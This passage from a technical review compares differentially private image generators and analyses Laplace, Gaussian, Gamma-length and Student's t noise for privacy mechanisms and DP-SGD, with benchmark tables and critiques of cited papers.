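| MNIST | 99.7% | 1.1, 99.3% | 2.5, 98.6% | 8.0, 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 5.7, 91.0% | 11.6, 88.1% | 27.8, 83.4% |
| CelebA | 97.7% | 7.0, 95.3% | 20.0, 95.2% | 48.0, 90.0% |
| Camelyon | 87.7% | 6.6, 86.3% | 20.3, 84.3% | 31.0, 84.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, switching from real to generated images lowers accuracy by 3.5 points even without any noise. Adding the noise lowers it by another 2.9 points at ε = 10 and 7.6 at ε = 1. On CelebA at ε = 10, the noise nearly triples the FID but lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. The classification task there is only to distinguish men from women, which is evidently still possible with much worse images of faces.

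When accuracy is near 100%, a small drop can mean many more errors. On MNIST at ε = 1, the classifier's error rate is 2.7%, nine times the 0.3% rate of a classifier trained on real digits.

FETA-Pro improves on DPDM at both privacy budgets, but CIFAR-10 remains hard. On that dataset, FETA-Pro has an FID of 69.0 and an accuracy of 47.0% at ε = 10, and an FID of 120.4 and an accuracy of 37.9% at ε = 1.

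### What happens to rare kinds of image?

A recall of 0.04 means 96% of the real CIFAR-10 photographs have no generated picture nearby. Recall doesn't show which photographs those are, but rare kinds are the most likely to be missing.

By definition, DP prevents a model from learning much from a single image. The noise also limits what it can learn from small groups of similar images. Suppose the gradients of k images all point in the same direction throughout training, each at the clipping threshold. With Dockhorn and colleagues' MNIST settings at ε = 1, their sum over training is about 0.25k standard deviations of the accumulated noise in that direction. It takes about 8 such images for the sum to reach two standard deviations, and about 36 at ε = 0.2. Real groups need more images because their gradients only partly align.

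FID barely changes when a generator stops producing a rare kind of image, such as hospital scans of a rare tumour. If an otherwise perfect generator replaces those images with common ones, its FID rises by at most their share of the data times their average squared distance from the replacements in feature space. If the share is 0.5% and the average squared distance is 200, FID rises by at most one point.

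There is very little direct evidence on minority groups. Dockhorn and colleagues found that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount for most digits as the privacy budget shrank, but MNIST has about equally many examples of each digit, so this is weak evidence about rare kinds of image. CIFAR-100 is a closer test of rarity because it has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and recall falls from 0.04 on CIFAR-10 to 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also falls, from 36.8% to 6.4%, but this drop can't be attributed to rarity alone because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than 10.

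*From Easy to Hard++* warns that private generators may amplify biases in the original data and recommends fairness audits, but its main results are averages over whole datasets. CelebA would allow a better test because it labels 40 attributes, such as glasses and apparent youth. A researcher could check which combinations of attributes still appear in the generated images at each privacy budget.

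### Very small budgets

Noise added to gradients grows quickly as ε shrinks, while noise added to a short summary of the data stays small. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, Gong and colleagues found the highest accuracy with two methods that add noise to a summary, DP-Kernel (71.2%) and DP-MERF (70.6%). Every method that adds noise to gradients scored lower. At ε = 10, DPDM, which adds noise to gradients, reached 85.6%, and DP-MERF reached only 62.2%.

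The crossover is plausible, but the exact ranking is uncertain. DP-MERF scored 62.2% at ε = 1, eight points below its result at ε = 0.2. This drop probably comes from chance or from the evaluation, since less privacy noise should not make a method worse. Dockhorn and colleagues themselves reported 72.3% accuracy at ε = 0.2, slightly above both summary methods, but they used different classifiers and a tuned sampler.

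### Larger pictures

Most of these scores are for pictures the size of a desktop icon. Gong and colleagues repeated the CelebA test at ε = 10 with larger pictures. Each cell gives FID and accuracy.

| Method | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 28.8, 91.8% | 106.7, 78.7% | 210.8, 71.1% |
| PrivImage | 11.3, 92.0% | 23.6, 91.3% | 106.3, 61.2% |
| DP-LDM | 40.4, 92.4% | 110.7, 90.2% | 156.1, 83.6% |
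| Private Evolution | 22.0, 74.2% | 26.8, 70.2% | 59.4, 68.9% |
| Average of all methods | 87.5, 84.0% | 188.4, 76.6% | 218.4, 65.6% |

A classifier that always predicts the more common sex scores about 61%, so PrivImage's 128 by 128 faces are useless for this task. DP-LDM, which works on compressed images, has the highest remaining accuracy. Private Evolution loses the least accuracy because it doesn't train on the private faces.

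Gong and colleagues attribute the decline to the finer structure of large images, which takes more precise gradients to learn. They also kept the networks at 3.8 million weights, which may be too few for 128 by 128 pixels even without privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues got a better FID of 78.3 at 64 by 64 pixels with an even smaller network, so tuning also matters here.

Newer work, such as *DP-SAPF* (2026), has started to test images at their original resolution. *DP-SAPF* adapts public models such as Stable Diffusion and tests on CelebA and Camelyon, both of which it notes some earlier studies had shrunk to 32 by 32. A good score on a shrunken scan is of little use to a radiologist, because shrinking removes fine detail from both the real and the generated images.

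### Do the scores measure quality?

DP-LDM's digits have an FID of 99.1, about as bad as DP-MERF's, yet a classifier trained on them reaches 95.5% accuracy. Gong and colleagues suggest that the digits have the right shapes but lack realistic texture, though their own follow-up shows that most of the high FID came from how the images were sized. MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels, and DP-LDM's original code enlarges them to 32 by 32. When Gong and colleagues did the same, DP-LDM's FID fell to 13.4 and DP-LoRA's fell from 95.4 to 12.1.

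FID is also poorly suited to digits. Inception-v3 is designed for colour photographs, so researchers copy the grey channel three times and enlarge each digit to 299 by 299 pixels. *StraightDP* (2026) follows this convention to keep its scores comparable. It compares 10,000 generated digits with the test set, while Dockhorn and colleagues generate 60,000, so FID can be calculated differently from one study to another. Small datasets are another problem, because FID requires estimating the covariances of 2,048 features. The survey *SoK* (2025) omits FID for this reason and relies on classifier performance.

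Other scores have faults of their own:

- The Inception Score rewards pictures that Inception-v3 classifies confidently and that cover many classes. It never looks at the private images. Private Evolution had the highest score on six of the seven datasets, but its accuracy was below the best method's on all of them.
- Feature Likelihood Divergence also penalises copying, and a negative value nominally means that the generated set is better than the original. DPDM scored −2.71 on Camelyon, although its pictures trained a classifier eight points worse than real ones did.
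- Recall can be high for useless pictures. On Camelyon, Private Evolution had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.01.

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) also measures structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness. On MNIST, as DP-SGD's noise grew, a diffusion model's SSIM fell from 0.53 to 0.36 and its FID rose from 66.9 to 182.8. A GAN's FID rose less, from 50.0 to 94.9. This is weak evidence against the view that diffusion models tolerate privacy noise better than GANs, because even at the lowest noise level the diffusion model's FID was far worse than a well-trained one achieves on digits.

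### Choosing the classifier, and what the budget leaves out

Training a classifier produces many versions of it, and the reported accuracy depends on which one a researcher chooses. For five of the twelve methods, the original researchers made the mistake of choosing the version that scored best on the private test images.

Gong and colleagues tried two replacements. One was to choose the classifier by its accuracy on held-out generated images, which lowered the reported accuracy by an average of 4.5 points at ε = 1 and 3.0 at ε = 10. The drop was 24.9 points for DP-Kernel on EuroSAT at ε = 10 and 50.8 points for DP-LoRA on MNIST at ε = 1. Inflation in the original scores explains only part of these drops, because poor generated images also make it harder to identify the best classifier.

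Their preferred method uses real validation images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. For each version of the classifier, they count the correct answers, add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and pick the version with the highest noisy count. At ε = 1, the noise changes a count by one image on average, out of 5,000 for MNIST, so it has almost no effect on the choice. The choice also doesn't add to the total ε, because the validation images are separate from the training images. Average accuracy was 1.3 points lower at ε = 1 and 1.1 points lower at ε = 10 than when they chose the version using the test set.

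In some cases the accuracy rose instead, as with DP-LoRA on MNIST at ε = 1, which went from 76.6% to 82.2%. No version can score higher than the best one on the same test, so the two figures must come from separate training runs. Runs can evidently differ by five points or more, so small gaps between methods in the benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better. *StraightDP* reports averages and standard deviations over three runs, which makes such gaps easier to judge.

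Like most earlier studies, the benchmark doesn't count the privacy loss from choosing settings such as the learning rate toward the privacy budget. Gong and colleagues limit this problem by keeping each method's published defaults.

The budgets also protect single images rather than people. *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis* (Gong, 2026) states that this limit applies to the whole line of work. For a person with k images, δ grows even faster than ε, and Dockhorn and colleagues give it as k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. With ten images, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it reaches 0.81, which is too high to give meaningful protection. To protect each patient, a hospital with several scans per patient would have to train at a much smaller budget per image, where the measured losses are largest.

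## Is Laplace noise better than Gaussian noise?

Laplace noise is much smaller than Gaussian noise for a single published number, such as a count of scans, at the usual privacy budgets. Gaussian noise becomes smaller at around seven to twelve numbers, depending on which formula sets it, so it is smaller for a gradient with millions of entries.

### One number

If one record can change the published number by at most Δ, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.41Δ/ε, while the classical Gaussian formula gives 4.84Δ/ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. For the hospital's tumour count at ε = 0.5, the standard deviations are 2.8 and 9.7.

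Dong, Su and Zhang (2021), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, point out how odd it is that the Gaussian mechanism has more than ten times the expected squared error of the Laplace mechanism, even though its guarantee is weaker because it needs a positive δ. The classical formula accounts for only part of the gap. At ε = 1, the tight formula lowers the Gaussian standard deviation to 3.73Δ, which is still 2.6 times that of Laplace noise.

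The difference comes from the tails. Let the true number be 0 on one dataset and Δ on its neighbour. With Laplace noise of scale b = Δ/ε, the privacy loss at an output y is

(|y − Δ| − |y|) / b

The Laplace privacy loss equals ε for every output below 0 and −ε for every output above Δ, and lies in between for the rest. The Gaussian privacy loss has no such limit, so σ has to be large enough to make big losses very rare. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the tight Gaussian mechanism has a typical privacy loss of about 0.27, and the loss exceeds 1 in only about one run in 6,000. That probability is larger than δ, but δ measures only the excess over 1, which is slight for most of these losses. At the same ε, the Laplace mechanism has a loss of exactly 1 in half of its runs.

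The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms don't protect a record equally well at the same ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly labels 10% of non-members as members can identify 27% of members under the Laplace mechanism and 15.5% under the tight Gaussian mechanism. Part of the extra Gaussian noise therefore provides protection that (ε, δ) doesn't reflect.

Allowing a small δ hardly helps Laplace noise. Dong and colleagues describe the truncated Laplace mechanism, which cuts off the tails and uses δ to cover the outputs that only one of two neighbouring datasets could produce. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cut is about 11 times the sensitivity from the centre. Almost none of the distribution lies beyond that point, so removing the tails lowers the variance by about 0.1%.

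### Several numbers

When noise is added to d numbers, the amount of Laplace noise depends on the L1 sensitivity and the amount of Gaussian noise on the L2 sensitivity. Suppose the L2 sensitivity is 1. If a record changes all d numbers equally, each changes by 1/√d, so the L1 sensitivity is √d. The Laplace noise on each number then has a standard deviation of √(2d)/ε, while the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise doesn't depend on d.

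With the classical formula, Laplace and Gaussian noise are equally large when 2d = 23.5, or d = 11.7, so Laplace noise is smaller for up to 11 numbers and larger for 12 or more. With the tight formula at ε = 1, they are equally large when 2d = 13.9, so Laplace noise is larger for seven or more. For a denoiser with 1.75 million weights, the Laplace noise on each weight would be about 500 times as large as the tight Gaussian noise.

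The same arithmetic applies when a hospital publishes a single number repeatedly. If the hospital adds up the ε of each Laplace release, Laplace noise is smaller than Gaussian noise for up to about seven releases. DP-SGD makes thousands of noisy updates, so under this simple accounting Gaussian noise would be smaller even for a network with one weight.

The amount of Laplace noise needed depends on how many of the hospital's published numbers one record can change. In a table of scans by diagnosis, each scan adds 1 to a single count, so the L1 and L2 sensitivities are both 1 and the Laplace noise on each count stays small however long the table is.

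*Count on Your Elders* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to running totals, which a hospital might update after every scan. One scan changes every later total, so protecting the totals directly would take a lot of noise. The method instead adds Laplace noise to subtotals arranged in a tree and computes each running total from a few of them. If each branch splits into 19, a million time steps need only five levels, and one scan affects one subtotal per level. Over T time steps, the method has a lower mean squared error than the best Gaussian method of its type when δ is below a constant multiple of about T^(−0.92). Since δ is normally below 1/T, this covers most practical cases.

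### Does Laplace noise have to grow with the number of weights?

The factor √d comes from insisting on pure DP. If we allow a small δ, it is enough for large losses to be rare.

Suppose a record shifts number i by sᵢ. With Laplace noise of scale b, the privacy loss from that number alone is at most |sᵢ|/b. The worst case, where every number contributes its maximum loss in the same direction, is extremely unlikely when d is large. The losses partly cancel, and the likely size of their sum depends on the sum of the squares sᵢ², which is the squared L2 norm. Andersson and colleagues use this to show that Laplace noise of scale b satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

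ε = (Δ₂/b) · (Δ₂/2b + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

or with ε = Δ₁/b, whichever is smaller. For an L2 sensitivity of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first formula gives a scale of 4.9, or a standard deviation of 6.9, for any number of weights. This is 1.9 times the tight Gaussian figure, which is a far smaller penalty than the factor of 500 under pure DP.

Andersson and colleagues also emphasise that Laplace noise becomes the better choice when δ is small enough, because its guarantee, ε = Δ₁/b, doesn't depend on δ. But for changes spread evenly over d numbers, δ would have to be smaller than about e^(−d), which for a neural network is far smaller than anyone would ask for.

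### Noise with a Gamma-distributed length

Ordinary Laplace noise is independent in every coordinate, which makes its density higher along the coordinate axes than in other directions. Another d-dimensional version of the Laplace distribution has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/s), which depends only on the Euclidean length of the noise. To sample it, one picks a direction uniformly at random and draws the length from a Gamma distribution with mean d·s.

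This noise satisfies pure DP with ε = Δ₂/s, so it needs only the L2 sensitivity. But its length still grows in proportion to d, whereas the length of Gaussian noise grows with √d. At sensitivity 1, this noise has an expected squared length of d(d + 1)/ε². *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that no other noise independent of the data can have a smaller expected squared length under a closely related guarantee, in which the privacy loss may grow by at most ε per unit of Euclidean distance. Changing the shape of the noise therefore can't avoid this growth under this kind of pure guarantee.

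The table gives the standard deviation of the noise added to each number when ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the L2 sensitivity is 1. It assumes that a record may change all the numbers equally.

| Noise and guarantee | 1 number | 7 | 12 | 100 | 1.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, pure DP | 1.41 | 3.74 | 4.90 | 14.1 | 1,871 |
| Laplace, with δ (Andersson and colleagues) | 1.41 | 3.74 | 4.90 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
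| Gamma-distributed length, pure DP | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 10.0 | 1,323 |
| Gaussian, classical formula | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Gaussian, tight formula | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 |

Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, compared Gaussian noise with Gamma noise in DP-SGD. They trained a logistic regression classifier on data about RNA sequences at ε ≈ 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then added features that were always zero to each record. These features carry no information, so they would not affect a classifier trained without privacy. As the number of features grew, accuracy fell with Gamma noise but stayed the same with Gaussian noise.

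As the model grows, Gaussian noise on the useful weights stays the same, and Gaussian noise on the useless weights has no effect on predictions. Gamma noise fitted to pure DP becomes larger on every weight, including the useful ones, which would be the first to degrade.

A better calculation of the privacy loss can remove most of this disadvantage. *Approximate Differential Privacy of the $\ell_2$ Mechanism* (Joseph, Kulesza and Yu, 2025) shows how much smaller the Gamma noise can be when δ is positive. When there are many dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the change caused by any one record, so the privacy loss is usually far below its maximum. For each possible length of the noise, the method bounds the share of directions in which the loss exceeds ε, then searches for the smallest scale that keeps the total within δ. The resulting noise had a lower mean squared error than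 both Laplace and Gaussian noise across a range of budgets. It is the same as Laplace noise for one number, but its error approaches that of Gaussian noise as the dimension grows, so its advantage over Gaussian noise disappears at the dimensions that matter for neural networks.

### A central limit theorem for privacy

Dong and colleagues explain why such different kinds of noise behave alike. If a record shifts each of d numbers by 1/√d, and each number gets Laplace noise of scale b, then each number adds a small, independent amount to the privacy loss, positive or negative, of at most 1/(b√d). By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/b. The Gaussian mechanism with σ = b has almost exactly the same distribution of privacy loss. But Laplace noise of scale b has a standard deviation of 1.41b, so it adds 41% more noise for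 the same privacy.

Their theorem covers noise whose coordinates need not be independent. The density must be symmetric and log-concave, which means that its logarithm curves downwards or is straight, so the tails are no heavier than exponential. Student's t noise is therefore outside the theorem. Once the noise is rescaled, two further conditions have to hold as the number of dimensions n grows:

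- For almost every direction in which a record could shift the output, the privacy loss is approximately a constant plus the slope of the log-density in that direction.
- The vector of slopes of the log-density has a length close to √n for almost every draw of the noise.

Under these conditions, the mechanism's privacy approaches that of a Gaussian mechanism as the number of dimensions grows, except for a share of directions that shrinks to zero. Dong and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for densities proportional to exp(−‖x‖ₚ^α) with p and α at least 1, where ‖x‖ₚ is the Lp norm. This family includes Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and noise with a Gamma-distributed length. In numerical tests, the match was already close at 30 dimensions.

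The excluded directions are those where the problem is low-dimensional. If a record changes only one number, the noise on the other numbers is irrelevant, and the privacy loss has the same shape as for a single release. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that their theorem is not a valid privacy guarantee, since DP has to cover every possible record. But the theorem still limits what other noises can achieve, because a valid guarantee also has to cover the remaining directions, where the noise can do no better than its Gaussian limit.

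### Fisher information and wasted noise

The size of the matching Gaussian noise depends on the Fisher information of the original noise. For noise on one number with density p, this is the average squared slope of the log-density:

I = E[(d ln p(x) / dx)²]

When the log-density is steep, a small shift changes the probability of an output a lot, so an attacker can detect the shift more easily. For Gaussian noise, the Fisher information I is 1/σ². For Laplace noise, the log-density has a slope of 1/b or −1/b everywhere except at the peak, so I is 1/b².

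In many dimensions, a record that shifts the output by a distance of 1 has the same protection as under a Gaussian mechanism with μ = √I. The damage to the published numbers depends on the variance of the noise. Multiplying the two gives a measure of waste that doesn't change if we scale the noise up or down:

- For Gaussian noise, variance × Fisher information is σ² · 1/σ² = 1.
- For Laplace noise, it is 2b² · 1/b² = 2.

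The Cramér–Rao inequality implies that the product is never below 1. Dong and colleagues extend this to n numbers, showing that μ² × expected squared error is at least n. Gaussian noise meets this bound exactly. For Laplace noise the product is 2n, so it needs twice the variance of Gaussian noise for the same μ. For noise with a Gamma-distributed length the product is n + 1, which is almost as good as Gaussian noise when n is large.

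Laplace noise does even worse if the largest error matters more than the average. At equal privacy, the largest error among 1.75 million weights would be nearly three times as large with Laplace noise as with Gaussian noise, because Laplace noise has heavier tails.

### Laplace noise in DP-SGD

A trainer can avoid increasing the Laplace noise in DP-SGD by clipping each gradient to a fixed L1 norm, but this shrinks the gradient. For a network with 26,000 weights, a gradient with normally distributed entries has an L1 norm about 129 times its Euclidean length. Clipping it to an L1 norm of 1 leaves a Euclidean length of less than 0.008, compared with 1 under L2 clipping, so most of the useful signal is lost.

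In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine Laplace noise with L2 clipping. For each weight, they calculate the privacy loss of one training step from the size of that weight's entry in the clipped gradient. They then add up the losses for all the weights, but the total depends on a private gradient, so they need an upper bound that holds for every gradient of length at most C.

To find one, they use majorisation, a way of comparing how unevenly two lists of numbers are distributed. The argument has three steps:

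1. The privacy loss from a weight grows faster and faster as its gradient entry grows. If two gradients have the same L1 norm, the more uneven one therefore has the larger total. (Sums of squares behave the same way: 3² + 1² is more than 2² + 2².)
2. In any gradient of length at most C, the k largest entries add up to at most C√k, ignoring their signs.
3. The researchers construct the list C(√i − √(i−1)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whose first k entries add up to exactly C√k. For C = 1, it begins 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27. The total for this list is at least as large as the total for any clipped gradient.

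The trainer can then calculate the privacy budget from this one list without looking at the data.

The bound is somewhat loose because the list is longer than any clipped gradient. With C = 1, a clipped gradient has a Euclidean length of at most 1, while the list's length is about 1.9 for 26,000 weights and 2.4 for 125 million. When the noise is large, the privacy loss depends mostly on the squared length, so the method adds roughly twice as much Laplace noise as an exact calculation would require. Mohammady and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the losses over millions of weights inflates the bound, and they recommend the method mainly for small and medium-sized networks.

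The proof in *LAP2* also has a gap. DP-SGD draws one random batch per step, so an image affects either all of the weights in that step or none of them. The formula in *LAP2* applies amplification by subsampling to each weight separately and adds the results, as if every weight had its own random batch. This can understate the privacy loss. For example, suppose each of 100 weights multiplies a certain moment of the likelihood ratio by 1.05. Together they multiply it by about 131, an increase of 130, but the separate increases of 0.05 add up to only 5. If each factor is 1.001, the two calculations differ by only about 5%. The error is therefore small when the noise is large relative to the gradients, but it can be serious when the noise is small. The reported ε values are not proven until someone repeats the calculation with a shared batch.

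### How LAP2 performs

Mohammady and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, not image generators. The table shows test accuracy for some of their image experiments. They trained small networks from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 they adapted a vision transformer already trained on other images.

| Dataset | ε | Gaussian | Laplace, L1 clipping | LAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
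| MNIST | 3.42 | 97.3% | 51.8% | 96.8% |
| MNIST | 0.88 | 96.1% | 16.4% | 93.3% |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 87.4% | 10.4% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.42 | 83.7% | 55.1% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 80.3% | 28.2% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.13 | 72.6% | 14.7% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.75 | 97.2% | 53.6% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.5 | 96.9% | 47.0% | 98.2% |

Laplace noise clearly works better with L2 clipping than with L1 clipping, where it fails almost completely. But Gaussian noise still had higher accuracy in all ten comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including those not shown here. On MNIST, Gaussian noise had its largest lead at the smallest privacy budget, although the researchers expected Laplace noise to do best when privacy was strict.

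Mohammady and colleagues' main result comes from text. They adapted RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At ε = 0.54, accuracy was 87.88% with LAP2, 87.16% with Gaussian noise and 48.97% with ordinary Laplace noise. LAP2's lead over Gaussian noise is about 13 of 1,821 test sentences, which could easily be chance.

Other results for the same model varied a lot. At ε = 1.16, LAP2 scored 83.3% on the film reviews, compared with 89.7% for Gaussian noise. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the two were nearly equal at larger privacy budgets, but at ε = 0.52 LAP2 fell to 60.9%, compared with 80.4% for Gaussian noise. LAP2 clearly led when a small language model wrote descriptions from tables of facts. At ε = 0.4, it scored 26.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 16.2 for Gaussian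 noise.

A consistent advantage for Laplace noise in models this large would be surprising, because it needs twice the variance of Gaussian noise in high dimensions and the majorisation bound adds still more. Tuning or the gap in the privacy proof might explain some of the better results.

### Laplace noise with a random scale

*PLRV-O* (Yang, Stout and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team, goes further by making the scale of the Laplace noise random. A Gamma distribution with two adjustable parameters governs the scale. A trainer can choose these parameters to suit the model size, batch size, number of steps and clipping threshold, whereas ordinary Laplace or Gaussian noise has only one.

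The reported gains are much larger than those of LAP2. On CIFAR-10 with a pretrained vision transformer, accuracy at ε ≈ 0.5 was 94.0%, compared with 83.9% for Gaussian noise. On film reviews with a larger version of RoBERTa, accuracy at ε ≈ 0.2 was 92.2%, compared with 50.3% for Gaussian noise, which is no better than guessing.

The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret because the Gaussian baseline differs by 13 points between two papers, which is more than the claimed gain of 10. In the later *LAP2* experiments, Gaussian noise reached 96.9% with a pretrained vision transformer at the same privacy budget, which is higher than the PLRV-O result. The two papers may have used different models and settings. PLRV-O also uses majorisation to allow L2 clipping, so its privacy calculation needs the same check for shared batches.

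### Between Laplace and Gaussian

Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, tested a family of noise distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), where β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian. They clipped each gradient by the Lβ norm, with the same β as the noise, which makes the privacy calculation for millions of weights the same as for one.

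They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, census records and film reviews, with β between 1 and 2. For each β, they tuned the other settings and repeated every run three times. Gaussian noise (β = 2) did as well as or better than every other choice. On CIFAR-10, it gave the best accuracy, 63.7% at ε = 1 and 69.4% at ε = 3.

The effect of β was fairly small overall, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in performance under ordinary Laplace noise in the *LAP2* experiments. Separate tuning for each β may explain part of the difference, since Mohammady and colleagues list a single set of training settings for each image dataset.

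The shape of the noise also mattered little in a low-dimensional task. In a method called PATE, many models trained on separate parts of the private data vote on the label of each new image, and noise added to the votes hides the influence of any one part. Rinberg and colleagues tested this method using stored votes from 250 models on images of digits and house numbers. The winning labels were about equally accurate for every β from 1 to 2.5 and slightly less accurate above that.

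A small departure from Gaussian noise does little harm, and Fisher information may explain why. The formulas of Dong and colleagues give variance × Fisher information as 1.10 at β = 1.5, so in high dimensions this noise needs only 10% more variance than Gaussian noise for the same privacy. Clipping by a norm other than L2 is a further disadvantage. Rinberg and colleagues could not test β above 2 in DP-SGD because the privacy calculation then depends on the number of weights. However, the product is 1.13 at β = 3, so tails lighter than the Gaussian's are unlikely to help a large network either.

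## What do Student's t and other heavy-tailed noises offer?

Student's t noise can give pure DP, which Gaussian noise cannot. For a single number with a fixed sensitivity, it usually has to be somewhat larger than Laplace noise, but it does better when the amount of noise depends on the data. For the millions of weights in an image generator, Gaussian noise needs the smallest variance.

### Why heavy tails limit the privacy loss

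The Student's t distribution with v degrees of freedom has the density

f(x) = c · (1 + x²/v)^(−(v+1)/2)

where c is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Far from the centre, the density falls like 1/|x|^(v+1), which is slower than any exponential. A smaller v means heavier tails. At v = 1 this is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, and as v grows the distribution approaches a Gaussian. The variance is v/(v − 2), so it is finite only for v above 2.

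When v is a whole number, one can sample from the distribution by drawing v + 1 standard normal values and dividing the first by the root mean square of the others. Extreme results mostly occur when the others are all close to zero.

The privacy loss from a small shift depends on the slope of the log-density. For Gaussian noise, this slope grows without limit in the tails, and for Laplace noise it is constant. For Student's t noise it is

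−(v + 1)x / (v + x²)

which is steepest at x = ±√v, where its size is (v + 1)/(2√v), and falls back to zero further out. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, use this to prove that a shift of size s costs at most |s|(v + 1)/(2√v) in privacy loss. An output far out in the tail tells an attacker almost nothing, because both datasets would produce it with nearly the same probability.

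### One number with a fixed sensitivity

To satisfy pure ε-DP for a number with sensitivity Δ, this bound requires noise with a standard deviation of

(v + 1) / (2√(v − 2)) · Δ/ε

This standard deviation is 2.00Δ/ε at v = 3, falls to a minimum of 1.73Δ/ε at v = 5, and rises to 1.94Δ/ε at v = 10. Laplace noise needs only 1.41Δ/ε. At ε = 1, the best Student's t noise is less than half as large as Gaussian noise, which needs 3.73Δ even with δ = 10⁻⁵.

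The bound is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that the log-density has its steepest slope along the whole shift. The exact maximum loss is (v + 1) · arsinh(s/(2√v)), which lowers the standard deviation for v = 5 and ε = 1 only from 1.73Δ to 1.72Δ. The gap between the bound and the exact loss matters more at large budgets. With the exact loss, noise with v = 3 has a standard deviation of 0.083Δ at ε = 10, compared with 0.141Δ for Laplace noise. By the author's own calculation, Student's t noise has a smaller standard deviation than Laplace noise once ε exceeds about 6. At that budget, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become 99.7% sure, so the advantage has little practical value.

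Under pure DP, Student's t noise has to grow with the L1 sensitivity, like Laplace noise. At ε = 1, if a record changes all the numbers equally, Gaussian noise is smaller when there are five or more numbers.

### When the noise depends on the data

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the median age of 101 patients, with ages between 0 and 100. If 50 patients were aged 0 and 51 were aged 100, replacing one patient could move the median by 100 years, so the sensitivity is 100. In a real dataset, the middle three ages might be 59, 60 and 61. Replacing one patient could then move the median by at most one year, so the local sensitivity of that dataset is 1.

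Scaling the noise directly to the local sensitivity would leak information. If the middle three patients were all aged 60, the local sensitivity would be zero and the hospital would publish exactly 60. Replacing one of these patients could make the local sensitivity positive, and the hospital would then add noise. An attacker who saw exactly 60 could therefore rule out the dataset with the replaced patient.

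Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith proposed smooth sensitivity in 2007 to prevent this. It also takes into account the local sensitivity of every other dataset D′, but gives less weight to datasets further away:

S(D) = max over D′ of e^(−γk) · (local sensitivity of D′)

Here k is the number of records in which D and D′ differ, and γ is a smoothing parameter. At γ = 0.1, if D′ differs from D in 30 records, its local sensitivity is multiplied by about 0.05. Replacing one record changes S by a factor of at most e^γ. A larger γ lowers S but allows it to change more between neighbouring datasets.

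The noise must now hide a change in its own scale as well as a shift. The privacy loss from a change of scale grows in proportion to the distance from the centre with Laplace noise, and with the square of that distance with Gaussian noise, so no finite ε bounds it for every output. Bun and Steinke show that with Student's t noise this loss is at most γ(v + 1) for every output. They note that pure DP with smooth sensitivity is possible only if the tails fall off as a power of the distance.

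Laplace noise still works with smooth sensitivity if δ is positive. In Bun and Steinke's analysis, the change of scale uses (e^γ − 1) · ln(1/δ) − γ of the privacy budget. At γ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this is 1.11, more than the whole budget at ε = 1. At the same γ, Student's t noise with v = 3 uses 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to cover the shift.

### How much better Student's t does

Bun and Steinke tested several noise distributions by estimating the mean of normally distributed data. They discarded equal numbers of the largest and smallest values, averaged the rest, and added noise scaled to the smooth sensitivity. They repeated each experiment a million times. For Student's t they used v = 3.

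With 201 records and ε = 1, the variance of the best private estimates was about twice that of the ordinary average. With 1,001 records it was only 10% higher, and most of that increase came from discarding data rather than from the privacy noise. Noise from a new distribution, the product of a Laplace variable and a log-normal one, generally gave the lowest variance, with Student's t close behind. Laplace and Gaussian noise were often much worse, although in many settings they did as well or better.

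The comparison slightly understates the case for Student's t, because it was the only one of these noises to give pure DP. But Student's t noise with v = 3 has no finite third moment, and Bun and Steinke advise against it for confidence intervals.

*Smooth Sensitivity Revisited* (Hladík and Tětek, 2024) introduces PolyPlace, a better distribution for pure DP. It also has power-law tails, but at every output the privacy losses from a small shift and a small change in scale add up to exactly ε, so the whole privacy budget is used. As γ approaches zero, PolyPlace becomes the Laplace distribution.

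The table gives the standard deviation of each noise at ε = 1, as a multiple of the smooth sensitivity, using the best v for Student's t. The third column uses Bun and Steinke's bound, and the fourth uses a tighter bound explained below.

| γ | Laplace, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Student's t, published bound | Student's t, joint bound | PolyPlace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
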